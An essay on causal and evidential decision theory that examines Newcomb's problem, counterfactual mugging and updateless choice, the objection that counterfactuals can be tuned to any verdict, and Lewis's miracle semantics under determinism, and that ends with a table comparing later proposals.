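# Revised counterfactuals in causal decision theory and the objection that they can be tuned to any answer

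## Background: conditioning, counterfactuals and updateless choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice that values an act by the expected utility that would result if the agent did it, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), values an act by the expected utility conditional on the agent's doing it. The two theories pick the same act in most everyday choices. They differ where an act is evidence of something it does not cause, as in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In some cases, followers of both theories end up poorer than someone who committed herself before learning her situation. Several theorists have wanted a causal theory that recommends what such a person would commit to. Some still value an act by what would happen if the agent did it, but revise the meaning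 of "would", which philosophers already dispute in such sentences. Others change what the agent imagines varying, or her beliefs about which person she is or which moment she is in.

### Two ways of supposing an act

An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. These probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He overlooks the fact that studying makes him more likely to pass. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a similar example with numbers. Passing has utility 1 with studying and 5 without; failing has utility −8 with studying and −2 without. Not studying therefore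 has the higher utility whether the student passes or fails. But if the student has a 90% chance of passing with study and a 20% chance without, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6.

Nothing in that example turns on what "if she studies" means. Elsewhere a lot does, because there are two ways to suppose something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) shows the difference with a well-worn pair of sentences: "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" and "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've." Suppose that a lone fanatic other than Oswald fired the shots. Then the "did" sentence is true and the "would've" sentence is false, since nobody else stood ready to do it. Philosophers call sentences of the "would" kind counterfactuals. (The name misleads a little. An agent weighing two acts can ask what would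 happen if she did each of them, and she will in fact do one.)

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) apply the distinction to a choice. A rational agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she picked up the $1, we should infer that she had a good reason; perhaps a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she were to pick up the $1 instead of the $100, she would be poorer.

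EDT relies on the kind of supposition that goes with learning. It uses conditional probability: P(O | A), the probability of outcome O given act A, is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of A. CDT uses counterfactuals instead. Robert Stalnaker proposed the change in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, worked it out in print. They start from the thought that someone facing a major decision rationally asks, Gibbard and Harper write, "what would happen if he performed that act". With u(O) for how much the agent values an outcome, and A □→ O as shorthand for "if I did A, O would happen", the two rules are

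EDT: V(A) = Σ P(O | A) · u(O)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · u(O)

Each sum runs over the possible outcomes. The letters follow Gibbard and Harper, who used V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants. P(A □→ O) is the agent's degree of belief in the whole counterfactual, that O would result if she did A. The probability calculus does not determine what that degree should be, so she also needs a view about what would happen.

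The causal formula also assumes that for every act there is some definite outcome that would follow, as Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. Suppose I offer you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose $99 or $100. But if there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" both have probability zero, so the sum is zero and the formula wrongly permits you to take the bet. Lewis, Brian Skyrms and others have built versions of CDT that replace definite outcomes with chances or with hypotheses about what depends on the act. In the cases below, the act and the contents of the boxes determine the outcome, so the simple formula is enough.

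### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B or take both. A predictor has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. Her predictions are right 99% of the time, both for people who take only box B and for people who take both. The agent knows all this and cares only about the money.

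| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT conditions on each act. Given that the agent takes one box, the probability that it is full is 0.99; given that she takes both, it is 0.01. So

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and she takes one box. The predictor hardly needs to be good for this. With these sums of money EDT favours one box as soon as her accuracy passes 50.05%.

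For CDT the relevant probabilities are those of sentences such as "if I took only box B, I would get a million". The predictor has come and gone, and nothing the agent does now alters what is in the box. So she would get a million by taking box B alone just in case the million is already there, and the probability of the counterfactual equals the probability that the box is full. Call this q. It is the same number whichever act she supposes:

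U(one box) = 1,000,000q

U(both) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Under CDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever q is. An agent who knows she follows CDT will expect the predictor to have foreseen that she takes both, so she will put q at about 0.01. She then values taking both boxes at $11,000, the same as under EDT. The two theories differ only on the act she rejects. She thinks taking one box would have brought her $10,000 in expectation, whereas under EDT its expected value is $990,000.

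Schwarz gives the arguments that people on each side tend to find obvious. One-boxers argue that nearly everyone who took one box before got a million, nearly everyone who took both got a thousand, and the agent can choose which group to join. Two-boxers ask her to imagine a friend who has seen inside box B and will signal which choice is better for her. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent knows this advice before she gets it, so she may as well act on it. Two-boxers also reply that the one-boxers' greater wealth is no reason to take one box, just as the fact that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers is no reason to buy a business-class ticket. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years without settling it.

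EDT's usual calculation assumes that the agent gives each act a nonzero probability. Conditional probability divides by the probability of the act, so if she is certain that she will take both boxes, V(one box) is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that EDT could lead someone with such extreme beliefs about herself to any act.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph gives a more mechanical way to state what CDT holds fixed. It is a set of variables with arrows running from causes to their direct effects, together with a rule for each variable that gives its value, or the probabilities of its values, from those of its direct causes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of box B, and the act and the contents both have arrows to the payoff. If the agent learns that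 she takes one box, she reasons back up the arrow from act to predisposition, then down through the prediction to the box, and her probability that the box is full becomes 0.99. An *intervention* instead sets the act to "one box", cuts the arrow from the predisposition to the act, and recomputes only the variables downstream of the act. This changes the payoff but not the prediction or the contents of box B, which are not downstream, so the probability of a full box stays at q. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this operation as do(Act = one box), and Yudkowsky and Soares use it to state CDT as the rule of choosing the act a with the highest expected utility given do(Act = a).

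On this approach, "if I took one box, the box would be full" means, by stipulation, that the box is full after the intervention. Gallow notes that interventionists stipulate that everything outside the act's causal influence stays fixed, whether or not ordinary English counterfactuals always behave that way. The arithmetic gives the same result as before, but the graph shows which variable the theorist has set by hand and which arrows she has cut.

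### Policies and updateless choice

Both formulas contain a probability function P, and it matters at what time the agent has it. On the standard view, P is her probability function at the time of choice, after she has conditioned on everything she has observed. She then compares her acts by conditioning on each one (EDT) or by asking what would happen if she performed it (CDT). *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), published on the forum LessWrong, presents a puzzle that challenges the initial conditioning on observations.

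Omega, a perfectly honest and highly skilled predictor, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so it asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Do you pay?

Before the toss, being someone who pays looks like an excellent bargain:

0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = 4,950

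Before the toss, being someone who refuses is worth 0. Once the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0. EDT and CDT agree about this, because you lose $100 whether we condition on your paying, as in EDT, or consider what would happen if you paid, as in CDT. You would get the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads, and you now give that probability zero.

Nesov rules out the usual reasons to give Omega the $100. You will never meet Omega again, so no reputation is at stake. You also learned of the game too late to sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you refused, which would have made refusing cost more than paying.

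A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. Here the agent has to act only if Omega asks for payment, so there are two policies, paying when asked and refusing when asked. The *ex ante optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected utility before the agent observes anything, which here is paying. *Updateless choice* means following the policy that looks best given the beliefs one held before one's observations, even when those observations make the act it prescribes look bad.

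An updateless agent still uses what she observes. Her policy can assign different acts to different observations, so she has to look to know which act it assigns now. But she does not use the observation to revise the probabilities by which she ranks the policies. The name "updateless" suggests that she ignores what she sees, and some of Nesov's readers misunderstood it that way.

The best policy depends on those probabilities. A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces a second being, No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent initially assigns probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega with its coin. A policy of paying Omega then has an expected value of $4,950(1 − p), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000p, so paying is optimal only while p is below about 0.33. Updateless choice is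 therefore always relative to some earlier state of belief, and an agent who started with a p above that threshold would be right, by the same standard, to keep her $100.

Readers who would pay mostly argue that one should want to be the sort of person who pays, since that person has better prospects before the toss, and that wanting this is pointless unless one does pay when asked. A simple reply is that the coin has already landed tails. It would have been good to be that sort of person before the toss, but it does not follow that there is anything to gain by acting like one now.

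### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Readers who find the mugging too odd to rely on can get the same structure from a small change to Newcomb's problem. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the idea to Gibbard and Harper, whose subject takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and then decides whether to take the extra $1,000. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. The agent walks in and sees $1 million in box B.

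CDT still recommends both boxes, because the million is there and would be there whichever act the agent chose. EDT now recommends both boxes too. In the opaque case it favoured one box because taking two was strong evidence that box B was empty, but it is no longer evidence of that once the agent can see the money. Conditional on box B being full, the probability that it is full is 1 whatever she does, so the expected payoff is 1,001,000 for two boxes and 1,000,000 for one under both theories. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a follower of EDT who knew that seeing the money would change her choice would pay for a blindfold.

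The ranking is reversed for policies. Suppose the agent always takes both boxes when she sees that box B is empty, so that her policies differ only in what she does when it is full. If her policy is to leave the $1,000, she has a 99% chance of finding the million and a 1% chance of finding box B empty and getting $1,000, for an expected payoff of $990,010. If her policy is to take both boxes, the same 99% accuracy gives her an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The ex ante optimal policy is therefore to leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million in box B. Followers of CDT and EDT who had notice before the predictor acted would both bind themselves to this policy if they could. Greene says that without such notice, both tend to end up poor.

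Most people who consider the case still say that she should take both boxes, and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius has called those who disagree "insane". Greene more charitably holds that the two camps are running different experiments. One experiment varies the act and controls for everything the act does not cause, and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. The other varies the decision theory that the agent follows and lets the predictor respond to it, and the people who leave the $1,000 get rich.

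## The objection that counterfactuals can be tuned to any answer

The formula for U does not determine when a sentence such as "if I did A, O would happen" is true. A causal theorist who wants her agent to leave the $1,000 can therefore keep the formula, adopt an interpretation of "would" on which box B would have been empty if the agent had taken both boxes, and still call the result causal decision theory. Her critics suspect that she could have reached any other recommendation the same way.

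### Three charges

This suspicion runs together three complaints, and a theory can be open to one of them without being open to the others.

The boldest version of the objection is that the theory rules out no choice, because for any act in any problem, some permitted reading of the counterfactuals makes that act best. Abram Demski comes close to stating this in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, where he describes a "permissive" CDT on which "almost any" counterfactual reasoning can be rational if it meets a few weak conditions. He describes this theory in order to reject it, but his reason is that a bookmaker could exploit its followers, not that it rules out no choice.

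A separate complaint is that the theorist chooses her reading of the counterfactuals after she knows which verdict she wants. A commenter on *Understanding updatelessness in the context of EDT and CDT*, a forum post comparing updateless versions of the two theories, grants that one could redefine the counterfactuals so that the updateless version of CDT works, but says this would be "sweeping small problems under the rug of a bigger problem". This complaint is about how someone arrived at the theory, so it can be fair even when the finished theory rules out a great deal.

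The indeterminacy objection is that no fact settles which of two rival counterfactuals is true, so even a theorist with no preferred verdict has no correct answer to find. Schwarz and the philosopher William MacAskill press versions of it against functional decision theory (FDT), the rule that asks which output of one's own decision function would have the best results. Causal graphs do not obviously remove the problem. The essay *Decision theory* describes three plausible ways an agent could use Pearl's graphs to work out what "would" happen if she did something she will not do.

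Orthodox CDT faces this problem too. In *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz, a convinced two-boxer, worries about what exactly CDT should say. Suppose you have every reason to choose B. If you chose A instead, perhaps you would have had different beliefs and desires that made A sensible. Now consider someone who is afraid of heights and keeps away from a cliff edge. On this reading, she would not have been afraid if she had gone to the edge. She may well prefer a fearless walk there to a fearful afternoon elsewhere, so the theory wrongly tells her to go. Alternatively, her motives would have stayed the same and a glitch in her brain would have made her go. She would then presumably have turned round at once and sought medical advice, which is not the outcome she needs to evaluate when deciding whether to take the walk.

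Dmitri, a commenter on Schwarz's post, suggests that when we suppose an act we hold certain things fixed, such as that the agent acts for reasons that continue to motivate her. He concedes that this "can seem a bit ad hoc" without a general theory of where these presuppositions come from, but adds that we need such a theory anyway to understand ordinary conditionals and causation. This is a good defence if someone develops that theory, since a rule with independent support couldn't be accused of being made to fit the cliff case. Schwarz remains uneasy because the walker still goes to the edge for no reason and against strong reasons, and it is unclear what she would say if asked why.

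One-boxers can make the same accusation against two-boxers. In the dialogue *Why one-box?*, one speaker calls the two-boxer's exclusive attention to causal consequences an "ad hoc, unmotivated restriction". The other replies that a follower of EDT could likewise complain that two-boxers ignore evidential implications, which two-boxers would call irrelevant. Here "ad hoc" means little more than that the speaker does not share the motive for the restriction. To support the charge, a critic has to show that the verdict was chosen before the theory that delivers it.

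### What centring leaves open

A theorist's freedom to tune counterfactuals depends on what she must accept about them. Nearly everyone accepts *centring*, which says that if the agent does A, then what would happen if she did A is what actually happens. Centring is the basic axiom of Demski's permissive theory, and he points out that it makes it possible to refute a counterfactual. For example, an agent who believes that pressing a button would ring a bell can test that belief by pressing the button and listening.

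Centring fixes part of an act's value. With probability P(A) the agent does A, and what A would bring her is then what it does bring her. Her expectation in that case is V(A), the value EDT gives the act. With probability 1 − P(A) she does something else. Write W(A) for the utility she thinks A would have brought her in that case. Then

U(A) = P(A) · V(A) + (1 − P(A)) · W(A)

and centring puts no limit on W(A).

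An agent must choose between a prize worth 1 and a prize worth 3, with no predictor or trick involved. She thinks she is 90% likely to take the smaller prize. She believes that taking the smaller prize would get her 1, whether or not she actually takes it, but that whenever she leaves the larger prize, taking it would have got her nothing.

U(take the 1) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1

U(take the 3) = 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3

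So she takes the worse prize, and her beliefs satisfy centring. She need not learn from experience that she is wrong, either. If she takes the 3 one day and gets 3, that is what she expected to happen on days when she takes it, so it does not refute her belief about the other days.

The trick works for any act. Let m and M be the lowest and highest utilities that the counterfactuals may involve. To favour A, set W(A) = M, and set W(B) = m for every rival B. Then

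U(A) − U(B) = P(A)(V(A) − m) + (1 − P(A))(M − m) − P(B)(V(B) − m)

P(B) is at most 1 − P(A) and V(B) is at most M, so the amount subtracted is at most (1 − P(A))(M − m). The difference therefore cannot be negative, and A comes out at least as good as every rival. Sometimes tuning can achieve only a tie. If 1 and 3 are the only utilities allowed in the prize example, both prizes can reach 1.2 and neither can win by this method. If one outcome worse than 1 or better than 3 is also allowed, the worse prize can win again.

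The more confident the agent is that she will do A, the less room there is to tune U(A), so the acts with the most room for tuning are the ones she expects not to do. When P(A) is 1, W(A) drops out and U(A) equals V(A). Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, makes the related point that once we take into account that the agent will condition on her act, her credences in counterfactuals about it collapse into ordinary conditional probabilities.

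No one defends centring as a complete theory of counterfactuals, and anyone would agree that the 3 is worth 3 whether or not the agent takes it. But a respectable semantics can produce the same kind of error. In *An argument against some causal decision theories*, Schwarz imagines that you would like a walk, but only in dry weather, and it is pouring. A dry walk is worth 5, a wet one −5, and staying in at most 1. You think it 20% likely that you will go. Gibbard and Harper's formula requires a division into states, and "rain" and "no rain" are adequate. But Schwarz replaces "no rain" with "either it doesn't rain, or you walk if and only if you don't actually walk".

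The added clause is never true of the actual world, so the long sentence is equivalent to "it doesn't rain", and a walk in that state is worth 5. If you stay in, then in the nearest situation where you walk, you do not *actually* walk, because "actually" still refers to the world where you stayed in. The clause, and therefore the long sentence, is true in that situation even if it is raining. You stay in with probability 0.8, so "if I walked, the long sentence would be true" has a probability of at least 0.8. Walking then gets at least 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, so you go out into the rain. V(walk) is correctly −5. The error is entirely in W(walk), which the change of wording has raised to 5.

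### Two readings of Newcomb's problem

The dispute over Newcomb's problem is entirely about which W to choose. If the predictor is perfect and the agent thinks it 50% likely that she will take one box, V(one box) is 1,000,000 and V(both) is 1,000.

On the causal reading, supposing a different act does not change the contents of box B. If she in fact takes both boxes, box B is empty, and taking it alone would have brought her nothing. If she takes only box B, it is full, and taking both would have brought her 1,001,000. On a prediction-tracking reading, the predictor would have foreseen whichever act we suppose, and the contents of box B would have matched that prediction.

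| | V | W, causal | U, causal | W, tracking | U, tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 501,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both readings satisfy centring, but they recommend different acts. A theorist could also hedge, giving weight w to the tracking counterfactuals and 1 − w to the causal ones. Taking one box is then worth 500,000 + 500,000w, and taking both is worth 501,000 − 500,000w. One-boxing has the higher value once w exceeds 0.001, so with these payoffs a slight doubt about the meaning of "would" is enough to change the recommendation from two boxes to one.

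Orthodox causal theorists restrict W with an extra condition, which Fusco states. If the agent is certain that a state is causally independent of her acts, then supposing an act must not change the state's probability. The contents of box B are such a state, so the condition rules out the tracking column, and two-boxing follows. The charge that no choice is ruled out is therefore false of orthodox CDT in this problem, though it is true of the bare formula together with centring.

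Ordinary counterfactuals may not obey the orthodox condition. Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that they sometimes fail to track causal relations, and that on a plausible interpretation Gibbard and Harper's theory agrees with EDT. Cian Dorr and Arif Ahmed disagree over a similar case. Schwarz reports in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, his notes on a chapter of Ahmed's book, that a counterfactual version of CDT like Dorr's gives the recommendations Ahmed prefers in problems about the past and the laws of nature. Ahmed objects that a theory built on non-causal dependence does not deserve the name "causal". Schwarz answers that someone may be drawn to CDT by Newcomb cases, and by the thought that we should ask what would happen if we chose differently, without sharing Ahmed's view of causation. The name matters less than whether the theorist specifies which counterfactuals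 she means before she calculates expected utilities.

### Why updateless choice asks for more

Nobody has looked into box B in the standard Newcomb problem, so the tracking counterfactuals contradict nothing the agent has observed. With transparent boxes, they contradict her observation that box B contains the million. Her payoff depends only on her act and the contents of the boxes. If every counterfactual keeps the contents she sees, then taking both boxes earns her $1,000 more than taking only box B, however else the counterfactuals are adjusted. Leaving the $1,000 can be the better choice only if the counterfactual in which she takes both boxes may include an empty box B.

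Suppose we allow this, with the 99% accurate predictor and an agent who thinks it 50% likely that she will leave the $1,000. W(both) is then 11,000, the same as the value of a policy of taking both, and U(both) is 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 11,000 = 506,000. If leaving the $1,000 would still bring the million, it has a much higher value. But because of centring, she gets 1,001,000 in the cases where she does take both with the million in view, so an agent who is more than about 99.9% sure that she will take both still prefers to.

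A counterfactual can be true even if it contradicts what we see, as when someone looking at a dry street says that it would be wet if it had rained. But it is strange to let such a counterfactual guide the choice, because the agent then gives up $1,000 to avoid an empty box when she can see that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. When their agent sees a full box and imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which she would probably have seen an empty one.

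Counterfactual mugging is harder still. No reading of "would" helps if what the agent supposes is the act of paying Omega when asked. On any account of counterfactuals, if she paid, she would pay. But Omega asks only after tails, so whenever she pays, she ends up $100 poorer. She can get the $10,000 only after heads, when nobody asks her for anything and she does not pay. Gary Drescher, who had earlier devised a similar puzzle, observes that in Nesov's version the agent is told how the coin fell, whereas in his own she had to deduce it. Being told leaves her no uncertainty about the coin to exploit.

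The theorist has to change two things to make paying come out best. The agent must suppose something that can also be true on the heads branch, such as a policy of paying when asked, or an output of the decision function that Omega consults. The theorist must also restore the probability that heads had before the toss. Either change alone leaves the value of paying at −$100. With only the first, tails is still certain, so a policy of paying loses $100. With only the second, the agent still supposes the act of paying, which happens only after tails, whatever probability heads has. With both changes, paying is worth $4,950.

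*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) treats policy selection as distinct from the theory of logical counterfactuals, which concern what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave a different output. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a forum post on whether causal reasoning ever beats evidential reasoning, separates the two more sharply. It says that any theory, including EDT, becomes updateless if asked to choose a policy at the very start. Demski likewise says that none of his proposals about counterfactuals deals with counterfactual mugging.

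So the objection that counterfactuals can be tuned to "any answer" is overstated if a theorist may revise only the meaning of "would". It is more plausible if she may also choose what the agent supposes and which earlier beliefs count, since paying Omega was the best policy only for an agent who did not expect to meet No-mega. Drescher says that paying is easier to justify if the coin is quantum and every outcome occurs in some branch of reality, because the original probabilities then describe something physical. That would give the theorist a reason to use the earlier beliefs, but the reason would not follow from any theory of counterfactuals.

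### What could count against a theory of choice

It is not obvious what falsifying a theory of rational choice would involve, so unfalsifiability is not clearly an objection to a theory with this much freedom. A theory of rational choice does not predict what people do, so many people taking both boxes would not refute it. Freedom in the inputs is also not a defect by itself. If we may assign an agent any utilities we like, expected utility theory will permit any act, and the usual remedy is to find out what she wants before judging her choice. Similarly, the remedy for counterfactuals is to say what they hold fixed before using them to judge which act is rational.

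Philosophers mostly test these theories with counterexamples. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the causal dominance principle, on which the standard argument for two-boxing depends. Roughly, it forbids an act if another would bring more no matter what the facts outside the agent's influence are. They present cases in which they think following the principle is wrong. They still defend two-boxing, but with a different argument, so refuting a principle need not change the verdict it supported. Schwarz's walk in the rain is a stronger counterexample, because hardly anyone will say that the walk is a good idea. The transparent boxes case is a weak one, because each camp thinks the other's recommendation is mistaken.

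A theory can also fail because it cannot give two verdicts together. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, the philosopher Adam Elga discusses two verdicts that causal theorists want to give. The first is that if you care only about speaking the truth and are confident of a deterministic theory, you must answer "yes" when asked whether it is true. The second is that you must take both boxes when doing so causally dominates taking one. According to Fusco, Elga argues that no way of supposing an act can give the intuitive answer in a bet on the laws of nature and also recommend two-boxing when the payoffs depend on those same laws. This limits tuning because a theorist can choose counterfactuals that give either verdict, but must use the same choice for both problems.

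Bets offer another way to test an agent's counterfactuals. Demski claims that he can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss, against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from her conditional ones. If he is right, the agent's own preferences count against her counterfactuals, without any appeal to intuitions about Newcomb's problem.

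It is still legitimate to design a theory with cases in mind. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that Newcomb cases support CDT, that Ahmed's examples support EDT, and that we need a new account "to get all cases right". He proposes to judge an option by what probably happens in possible situations where the agent takes it and every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect stays the same. Known cases shaped this proposal, but it also applies to cases that Kment did not consider, and it can get them wrong. It would be fair to call his repairs ad hoc if he changed what stays fixed each time the proposal got a case wrong.

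Four questions separate the proposals that deserve the objection from those that do not:

1. What does the theory hold fixed when the agent supposes an act, a policy or an output?
2. Does the theorist settle this before she knows the verdict, by a rule that applies to new cases?
3. Which updateless verdicts follow, in particular with the transparent boxes and in counterfactual mugging?
4. What result would count against the theory?

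Orthodox CDT does reasonably well on these questions. It holds fixed whatever the act does not cause, and it settles this in advance so far as the causal facts are clear. Schwarz's cliff edge case shows the rule still needs detail, however. Orthodox CDT gives neither updateless verdict. A convincing counterexample to causal dominance would count against it, and so would a case where it has to give up one of Elga's two answers. A theorist who wants the updateless verdicts has to depart from it on the first question, what to hold fixed, and needs a reason other than the verdicts themselves.

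## Backtracking counterfactuals and the problem of determinism

An agent who supposes that she does something she will not in fact do has to suppose that something else about the world is different too. Most causal theorists work out what else would be different using a rule that David Lewis published in 1979. A possible world is a complete way things could be. On Lewis's approach, "if P were true, Q would be true" holds when Q is true in the worlds most similar to ours among those where P is true, and his rule determines which similarities count. The most similar worlds match ours exactly until shortly before the supposed event. Then a small "miracle" occurs, perhaps a few extra neurons firing, which breaks one of our laws of nature and brings the event about. After that, everything obeys our laws again.

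In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) asks what would have happened if he had begun driving to Princeton at noon yesterday, when he was in fact in his kitchen. If the past had stayed exactly the same right up to noon, he would have jumped from kitchen to car in an instant, and might then have crashed from surprise. Lewis avoids this by letting the miracle happen shortly before noon, early enough for Dorr to walk to the car as usual, so even Lewis's ordering changes a little of the past.

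Lewis did not claim that people always use this ordering. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara retells Frank Jackson's story of Fred, who teeters on the edge of a high roof and then steps down. One onlooker says that Fred would have died if he had jumped. Another replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net below, so he would have lived. Neither seems to have said anything false. Lewis called the first kind of claim a standard counterfactual and the second a backtracking one, because it changes the past to make sense of the jump. He also discussed two sentences he credits to W. V. Quine, that if Caesar had fought in Korea he would have used nuclear weapons, and that he would have used catapults. Lewis thought each is true in some conversations.

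### Horgan's case for one box

In 1981 the philosopher Terence Horgan used this flexibility to defend one-boxing with the causal theorist's own formula. If we rank worlds first by whether the predictor is right, and only then by whether box B has the same contents as in the actual world, we get the prediction-tracking reading from the previous section, and the formula favours taking one box. Horgan then asked what entitles the two-boxer to use the standard ordering instead.

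A two-boxer will probably say that the money is either there or not, and that either way she would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. But the second claim is itself a counterfactual, and it is true only on the standard ordering. On Horgan's ordering, an agent who finds a million after taking one box would have found nothing in box B had she taken both. So the defence risks assuming what it is supposed to prove. Dorr, who favours taking both boxes, gives much the same defence and says that it comes very naturally, which is probably true but doesn't answer Horgan's question of whether the defence is any good.

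A better answer is Lewis's argument that only standard counterfactuals describe what an event would cause. McNamara finds this convincing and so sets backtracking counterfactuals aside, since CDT is meant to rank acts by their causal consequences. This reason for the standard ordering doesn't depend on Newcomb's problem, and other cases support it. If Fred were deciding whether to jump, it would be disastrous for him to reason that there would be a net if he did.

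Someone on Horgan's side can agree about Fred, because she can let the prediction vary with the act without also letting nets appear. McNamara considers a version of this reply, which holds fixed whether the predictor is right rather than what is in the box. He answers that the agent's act can affect whether the predictor is right. If box B is full, taking both boxes makes the prediction wrong. The causal theorist James Joyce holds that in a genuine Newcomb problem the agent must believe she can make the prediction wrong, even if she is sure she won't.

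That is a good answer for someone who already thinks that causal influence is what matters to choice, but it gives nobody else a new reason to think so. So I think Horgan is right that a two-boxer cannot derive the standard ordering from premises a one-boxer would grant. But it doesn't follow that she chose the ordering to suit her verdict, since she would apply the same rule to Fred.

### Ahmed's two bets

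The standard ordering faces a different difficulty if the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that any two worlds that obey them are either exactly alike at every time or never exactly alike. The complete state of the world a million years ago, together with the laws, then entails everything that anyone does today. Suppose you did not blink just now. No world in which you blinked shares both that past and those laws, so if you had blinked, either the distant past would have been different or something would have broken a law.

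Gallow points out in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that each of these sounds wrong, because blinking does not seem to be a way of changing the early universe or refuting physics. The argument assumes that if several things would have been true, whatever they jointly entail would also have been true. Some philosophers doubt this for impossible suppositions, but blinking is possible.

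Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, turned the puzzle into two betting problems as objections to CDT. In the bet on the laws, L is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are the laws of nature. The agent is nearly certain of L and knows that nothing she does can affect whether it is true. She must bet for or against L.

| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on L | $1 | $0 |
| Bet against L | $0 | $1 |

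She should obviously bet on L. But suppose that L is true and she bets on it. On Lewis's ordering, if she had bet against L, a miracle would have made her do so. L would then have been false, and she would still have won.

Suppose she is 95% confident of L whichever bet she makes, and that if L is actually false, it would be false either way. Let a be her probability of betting on L. Betting on L would win only if L is true and she actually bets on it, since otherwise it would take a miracle or L is false already. Betting against L would win if L is false, or if L is true and she actually bets on it. So

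U(bet on L) = 0.95a

U(bet against L) = 0.95a + 0.05

and she bets against a theory that she thinks is 95% likely to be true. The difference is five cents whatever a is, so it does not help her to become more confident that she will bet on L.

The bet on the past concerns H, a detailed proposition about the state of the world at some time long ago. The agent is certain that H and L together determine that she takes the modest bet below, and that L and not-H together determine that she takes the bold one. She is again nearly certain of L.

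| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Modest bet | $1 | −$10 |
| Bold bet | $10 | −$1 |

On Lewis's ordering, whether H is true does not depend on which bet she takes. If h is her probability for H, the modest bet is worth 11h − 10 dollars and the bold bet 11h − 1 dollars, so the bold bet is worth $9 more. Yet she is almost certain that she will lose $1 if she takes the bold bet and win $1 if she takes the modest one. Kment compares the bold choice to betting that you are not making that very bet.

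Causal theorists disagree about how bad this is. Adam Elga points out that the argument for the bold bet has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. H is either true or false, the agent can't influence which, and the bold bet pays more either way. Some therefore accept the bold bet, though hardly anyone accepts betting against L.

### What the repairs hold fixed

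Gallow also uses a bet to argue against keeping the laws fixed and letting the past vary. The agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that the universe began in condition c. Bet a pays $10 if it did and nothing otherwise. Bet b pays $1 if it did and $11 otherwise. She should take a. But if the initial conditions would have been different had she chosen differently, b would be better by $1 whichever bet she takes. An agent who takes a gets $10 but would have got $11 from b, and an agent who takes b gets $1 but would have got nothing from a.

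Four philosophers have tried to improve on Lewis's rule, and their proposals differ in what stays fixed when the agent supposes a different act.

| | Held fixed | Bet on the laws | Ahmed's bet on the past | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | The exact past until shortly before the act | Against L | Bold | Both boxes |
| Dorr | The laws and the approximate past | On L | Modest | Both boxes |
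| Gallow | Whatever the act does not influence, one causal model at a time | On L | Apparently bold | Both boxes |
| McNamara | The answer to the question that matters in the context | On L | Modest | Both boxes |
| Kment | Every fact the decision does not affect | On L, in some versions | Modest | Depends on whether she thinks such facts determine her act |

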